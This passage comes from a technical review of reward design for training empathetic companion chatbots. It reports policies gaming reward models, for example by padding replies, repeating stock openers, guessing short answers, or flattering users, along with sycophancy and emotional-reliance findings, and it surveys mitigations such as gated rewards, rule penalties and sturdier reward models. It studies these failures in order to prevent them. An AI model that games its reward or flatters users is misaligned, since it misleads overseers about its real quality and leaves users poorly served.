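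This was a single run of one model, and it lacked the kind of control that Shi and colleagues asked Ibrahim and colleagues for. A second run with the same data and algorithm but a reward unrelated to empathy would show whether the losses came from the empathy reward or from reinforcement learning in general.

### Emotional reliance

A user may enjoy every conversation and still come to depend on the chatbot or see less of other people. Ratings collected after each reply can't detect this. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company was already studying emotional reliance but had not made it part of its pre-launch checks.

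A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants. The researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voice styles, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

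That is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use it more. Only the comparisons between assigned groups can establish cause, and those groups differed in voice and topic, not in how the chatbot was trained. To find out whether an empathy reward increases reliance, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots trained with and without it and follow them for weeks.

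### Models that claim to have feelings

A chatbot that says it enjoys someone's company may strengthen their attachment to it, and a humanlikeness reward could encourage such statements because people often make them. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, deliberately trained five small models to make such claims. They do not treat the results as evidence that the models feel anything.

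The researchers wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and used 90 for training. Each model gave four answers to a question, and a copy of the model without the new training scored how strongly each answer expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. GRPO then reinforced the higher-scoring answers. The researchers also trained each model to be more machine-like by flipping the sign of the reward. With five random seeds in each direction, there were 50 training runs.

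The models trained to express feelings were less sycophantic than the machine-like models on questions designed to invite sycophancy, but they were also less truthful on TruthfulQA. The first result is surprising if humanlike models tend to be more eager to please.

Ishikawa and colleagues compared the two trained versions with each other to cancel out the decline that any extra training tends to cause. But the difference between the versions doesn't show which one changed, which leaves room for other explanations. If an original model gave in to pressure 40% of the time, the humanlike version 39% and the machine-like version 50%, the humanlike version would appear far more robust than the machine-like one despite having barely improved on the original.

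The training questions may also have made the models less likely to change their answers when challenged. One of the ten question categories was resistance to change, which included "Do you feel resistant when your opinion is denied?" One of the sycophancy tests measured how often the model changed its answer after being told it was wrong. A model that had learned to defend its opinions would do well on that measure even when its first answer was wrong.

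## Reward designs that make gaming harder

Developers can make gaming harder when they convert a score into a reward, combine several rewards, train the reward model, or decide how far to take the chatbot's training. In experiments, remedies at each of these points have delayed gaming or limited the damage, but none has been shown to prevent it.

### Reference answers and yes-or-no rewards

Echo-N1 tests two changes to the reward computed from WorldPM, the scalar reward model that drove replies to their maximum length, without changing the model itself. When Zhang and colleagues used WorldPM's raw score, reward and reply length rose sharply together after about 3,000 training samples. They then gave WorldPM a fixed reference answer for each conversation and rewarded the policy with the estimated probability that its reply was better than the reference. This delayed the failure to about 4,000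 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly. Converting the probability to a yes or no delayed the failure further.

Both changes bought time, but WorldPM still preferred longer replies and the policy still learned to exploit that.

The reference answer probably helps because it reduces the reward gained from extra padding. Suppose the reference scores 2 and three increasingly long replies score 5, 8 and 11. The raw score rises by 3 each time, but the Bradley-Terry probability of beating the reference rises only from 95.3% to 99.8% to 99.99%. The longest reply still ranks first, so some incentive to pad remains.

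Zhang and colleagues think yes-or-no rewards help because they give a clearer signal and match how people compare replies. Another likely reason, inferred here and not tested in their work, is that GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight replies beat the reference and get 1 while six lose and get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the winners get an advantage of +1.73 and the losers −0.58. If the reward is instead a probability, and two replies get 0.71 while six get 0.70, the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.01, perhaps due to a few extra words, then moves the policy as strongly as the difference between winning and losing. With a yes-or-no reward, all eight of these replies would count as wins and the group would have no effect on the policy.

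*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend items, calculates how large this effect can get. With groups of eight, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51 for pass-or-fail rewards. For a reward averaged over 40 people's choices, it can magnify one person's choice 40-fold in the worst case. One run with averaged rewards broke down after about 850 steps, but another run, on a different model and with length under control, trained normally.

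A yes-or-no reward also magnifies some small differences, since probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1. Results from image generation suggest a second explanation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) replaced each image's score with its win share, the fraction of other images in the group that scored lower, and this substantially reduced a drift toward dark images. Win shares still magnify tiny differences, so ignoring those differences can't explain the improvement. But they prevent one extreme score from dominating. In a group of eight, a single outlier can get an advantage of 2.65 from raw scores, while the best image gets only 1.53 from win shares. A yes-or-no reward similarly gives a huge win no more credit than a narrow one.

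A direct test would train on WorldPM's probabilities with GRPO, leaving out only the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) isolates this step in its comparison of the three methods. If the failure then started later, the division would be at least part of the cause.

Yes-or-no rewards weaken training on users with unusual needs. According to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), the strength of the training signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of replies that pass. Users whom the policy satisfies 5% of the time therefore have less than half the influence of users whom it satisfies 50% of the time. The proposed fix is to scale rewards using each preference group's past results, which requires knowing which group a user belongs to.

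The quality of the reference matters too. The WorldPM experiment used high-scoring answers as references, so if Echo-N1's references were graded only 3 out of 5, the experiment doesn't show how much they protected against gaming.

### When style pays for missing empathy

Adding rewards lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Here is an invented comparison between a charming reply that shows little empathy and an empathetic reply that sounds stiff:

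| | Charming reply | Empathetic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy score | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Style score | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sum | **1.10** | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.18 | **0.24** |
| Penalty: empathy − 0.5 × (1 − style) | 0.15 | **0.30** |
| Gate: empathy × (1 + style) / 2 | 0.19 | **0.42** |

The charming reply scores higher only under the sum. The penalty has the same form as the one PERM applies with its bystander score. The reward with this penalty equals empathy + 0.5 × style − 0.5, and GRPO cancels the −0.5 because every reply gets it, leaving a sum in which style has half the weight of empathy. If the penalty's weight rises from 0.5 to 1, the charming reply again scores higher, with 0.1 against 0.

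Reducing the weight of the easier reward is not a reliable fix. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured how often a model solved a problem in at least one of four attempts:

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Solved | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
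| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Sum | 22% | 9 |
| Sum, with 90% of the weight on correctness | 21% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 22% | 9 |
| Gate on correctness | 58% | 175 |

With nine tokens, the model was guessing. In a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, Li, Woo and colleagues prove that treating two pass-or-fail rewards equally, as a plain sum does, drives the policy toward the one it can earn more reliably, whichever it favoured at the start. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which helps explain why a small weight doesn't prevent this. If none of eight replies is correct and two are short, the short ones might earn 0.1 and the rest 0, but the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

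Multiplying the rewards would have failed here too, because the product of two pass-or-fail rewards equals their minimum. A correct solution that ran too long received no reward, so the policy probably got more reward from short guesses that were occasionally right. In a companion chatbot, a product could likewise give no reward to a stiff reply that showed real empathy, so training would not reinforce the empathy.

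The gate avoids both problems. It gives no reward for brevity alone, half the reward for correctness alone and the full reward for both. However, it slightly reduces accuracy, and developers must decide which reward should be the gate. Li, Woo and colleagues train briefly on each reward separately and choose the one that changes the policy least, because they expect an exploitable reward to make the policy behave strangely. This method selected correctness every time, but they tested it only on mathematics and programming, where a program can check correctness. In a companion chatbot, the gate would be a learned judge with its own flaws.

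Echo-N1's formula adds two yes-or-no rewards, one for sounding human and one for beating the empathy reference. If sounding human is easier, then by the result above, training should drift toward style. But if each conversation gets only one of the rewards, as the paper's description of its data suggests, style can't make up for missing empathy within a reply. It's unclear from the paper which description is right.

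### Penalties written during training

A penalty can also target one habit. Baldo and colleagues, whose counselling chatbot learned to open most replies with "Okay", built a system called Dynalize that writes such penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one rule at a time, and only for a habit it finds in replies to at least two conversations. A smaller model checks every new reply against the current rules, and each broken rule lowers the reply's reward by 0.5 points. The system drops a rule once none of the sampled replies breaks it.

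Late in training, the chatbot averaged 3.84 on MindEval with Dynalize and 3.39 without it. Its rating for natural, unformulaic language was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 without. GLM 5.2 both wrote the rules and gave these ratings, which could have inflated the gain, but a different judge, Kimi K3, found a similar gap (4.05 with Dynalize, 3.59 without). Dynalize also helped in fiction writing, where the model trained without it put the word "galactic" in almost every story.

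The method can respond to a habit only after it appears. "Okay" spread just as fast as before until there was a rule against it. The MindEval score still fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 by the last step. A habit that the rule-writing model rates as good, such as excessive reassurance, might never get a rule. Checking every reply also takes extra computation, although the rule-writing runs in the background.

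### Training a sturdier reward model

The obvious remedy for WorldPM's preference for length is to balance its training pairs so that length no longer predicts the label, but doing this by deletion can discard most of the data. If the better reply is longer in 950 of 1,000 pairs, only 100 pairs remain. Shortening the better replies or lengthening the worse ones would keep more data, but could introduce other features that predict the label. Zhang and colleagues did not try any of these methods. Li, Woo and colleagues mention an alternative from 2024, ODIN, in which the reward model has separate outputs for length and quality, and the chatbot is trained only on the quality output.

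Developers can also train the reward model on examples built to fool it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, damage a reply, for instance by adding typing errors or an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model if the score goes up:

penalty = w × max(0, damaged score − original score)²,

where w sets the penalty's strength. If the score rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the penalty is 0.09w. If it falls, there is no penalty. They combined several kinds of damage and then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In the first three attacks, a program made up to 512 rounds of edits to a bad reply and succeeded if it outscored the good one. The last attack succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised a good reply's score.

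| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen using the model's own gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The training lowered accuracy on ordinary preferences only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. But a model protected against one attack often had little protection against another. Plausible word substitutions, the attack most like normal writing, still nearly always worked.

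The benefit in reinforcement learning was modest. When Gemini 3 Flash compared policies trained on the two versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, it chose those trained on the more robust version in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 39% to 43%. The policies trained on the more robust version also stayed closer to their starting point. An empathy reward model would need different examples, since a policy is more likely to add "That sounds really hard" than a random sentence. A developer could insert such stock phrases into replies and penalise any rise in score, but some of the phrases would be appropriate.

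Retraining the reward model on the policy's own hacks seems more realistic, but after one round the counselling chatbot still gamed the score, mostly through different habits. Gul and colleagues had more success by retraining their simulated user's humanlikeness classifier throughout training. Repeated retraining is easier for humanlikeness than for empathy, because the source of each message is already known, whereas empathy needs new judgements every round.

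A more general approach tries to keep irrelevant features out of the reward model altogether. The reward model that Miao and colleagues use to detect outliers, called InfoRM, compresses each reply into a representation S. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of replies, Y is the label for which one people preferred, and I measures shared information. The first term rewards keeping what predicts the preference. The second penalises keeping anything else about the replies, and β sets how strict the compression is.

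In comparisons judged by GPT-4 on helpfulness prompts, a Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM beat one trained with a standard reward model 58.5% of the time, lost 13.9% of the time and tied the rest. InfoRM also generally beat ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Ensembles help less when their models make the same errors.

But InfoRM's compression removes only information that doesn't help predict the label. Length did help in Echo-N1's pairs, so InfoRM would probably have kept it. The method is better suited to removing accidental patterns that a reward model memorises than to removing a bias present throughout the data.

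### Limiting how far training goes

Even a flawed reward can be useful if training stops before the flaws dominate. The KL penalty is meant to ensure this by keeping the policy near its starting point. In Miao and colleagues' comparisons, adding the penalty to the standard reward model made the resulting policy much less harmful and a little less helpful. On prompts about harmlessness, InfoRM's win rate against the standard model fell from 63.6% to 34.9% when the penalty was added, and its loss rate rose from 7.6% to 28.4%. InfoRM's lead on helpfulness grew slightly, to 64.4% against 9.9%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the standard reward model plus a KL penalty beat InfoRM on harmlessness, 37.8% to 29.7%.

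Miao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that grows with the distance between a reply's compressed representation and those of the starting policy's replies. The policy can then change its wording freely as long as the features that matter for preferences stay close to their original range. On Llama2-7B, InfoRM with this penalty beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness and by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness. Like the outlier test, the new penalty misses habits that look ordinary in any single reply.

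Early stopping takes less work, but someone has to test saved versions of the policy with a measure other than the training reward. Stopping the counselling chatbot at its MindEval peak, without any penalties, would have given a score of 3.69, compared with Dynalize's final score of 3.80. Stopping early would therefore have avoided the decline after the peak but given up a possible further gain.

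A second judge can provide the outside measure, preferably one from a different model family that played no part in training. Its scores also become less reliable with heavy use. For example, choosing the best of 50 saved policies by the judge's score is a mild form of best-of-n sampling, so some of the top policy's lead will come from the judge's errors.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a second assessment of each reply during training without making it the reward. If three replies score 5 and a fourth scores 9 by exploiting a flaw in the judge, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73 and discourages the others with −0.58 each. STAR-GRPO uses the second assessment to estimate how reliable each score is, then limits the influence of poorly supported scores on both the group's baseline and the update. In a medical reasoning task, this reduced overclaiming and improved quality according to an independent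 judge. If both assessments favor flattery, however, they would still agree, and the method could miss the inflated scores.

Fresh human ratings are the best protection against errors that judges share. They have to cover replies from the current policy, because ratings of earlier replies are little help in detecting habits that developed since. Collecting ratings is slow, and small samples are imprecise. With 100 independent comparisons between two policies, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, and halving that takes 400 comparisons. A developer could collect human ratings for only a few saved policies and ask raters about later effects as well as whether they liked the reply immediately, since people may like a reply that flatters them.

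### How much Echo-N1 improved

Echo-N1 combines several of these remedies. It uses a reference answer, yes-or-no rewards, judges that reason before giving a verdict, and a reasoning term that discourages the empathy judge from guessing during its own training. Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting chatbot on 30 simulated users with unmet cognitive, affective and proactive needs. Conversations ran for 12 to 45 turns. A case counted as solved if the chatbot made enough total progress and either pushed consistently in the right direction or brought the user close to having every need met.

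The untrained Qwen3-32B solved none of the cases. Echo-N1 solved 14, according to the paper's text, although its case-by-case table marks 17 as successes. Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial model, solved 4. The overall score also includes ratings of naturalness, pacing and narrative depth from a panel of four language models:

| Model | Simulated cases (60% of total) | Panel (40%) | Overall |
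|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.73 | 91 | 90.84 |
| Echo-N1 | 72.57 | 75 | 73.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 30.24 | 62 | 42.95 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 14.77 | 52 | 29.66 |

The gain is too large to be chance, and it appeared in long conversations even though the training used single replies. But the table compares Echo-N1 with the original Qwen model, so the gain reflects both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A separate test of single replies suggests that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The model with only supervised fine-tuning lost to the original in 64.8% of comparisons, while Echo-N1 beat the original in 79.9%.

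Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those comparisons imply that Echo-N1 should beat the fine-tuned model about 88% of the time, but it won only 65.9% of the time. The judge's preferences evidently depend on more than a single quality score for each model.

One component of the score for simulated cases also favours long conversations, because it adds up progress over all turns and has no upper limit. Echo-N1 scored 145.61 on it and Gemini scored 124.2, but Echo-N1 took about 32 turns per case, compared with Gemini's 22. Capping the component at 100 would lower Echo-N1's overall score to about 70, so the lack of a limit doesn't account for the improvement.

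Zhang and colleagues plotted the conversations and found that Echo-N1 made progress on users' cognitive needs, but most conversations stalled on the affective ones. They describe a chatbot that leans toward rational analysis and gives too little immediate emotional acceptance. Echo-N1's empathy judge had instructions to discourage this, so a higher reward did not reliably produce the intended behaviour.

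### Gemini as author, reference and judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the models evaluated, but it was also involved in nearly every stage of producing this result. It wrote and graded the replies used to train the empathy judge and supplied the reference answers that the policy had to beat. It then judged the single-reply test and the 30 simulated cases, and was one of the four models on the panel. If the panel's members counted equally, Gemini's judgements determined 70% of the overall score.

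A policy trained this way could improve by learning what Gemini scores highly, whether or not users like it too. The evaluation would then show that training had raised Gemini's scores, but not that it had helped anyone. As precautions, Zhang and colleagues had a separate model play the user without access to the scoring criteria, and they required Gemini to find evidence in each reply and match it to written descriptions. Fixed rules then turned its findings into numbers. These steps make the scoring more consistent, but it still depends on what Gemini counts as evidence of progress.

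The panel's average rating rose from 52 to 75, which offers some independent support because three of its members were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The paper doesn't report their ratings separately, so readers can't tell how large the gain is without Gemini's rating.

Human ratings could remove this circularity. The paper's conclusion lists "high-resolution human evaluation" as part of its test suite. People wrote the test dialogues and checked training data, but the paper doesn't report that anyone rated Echo-N1's replies, or talked to the finished chatbot and said whether they felt understood.
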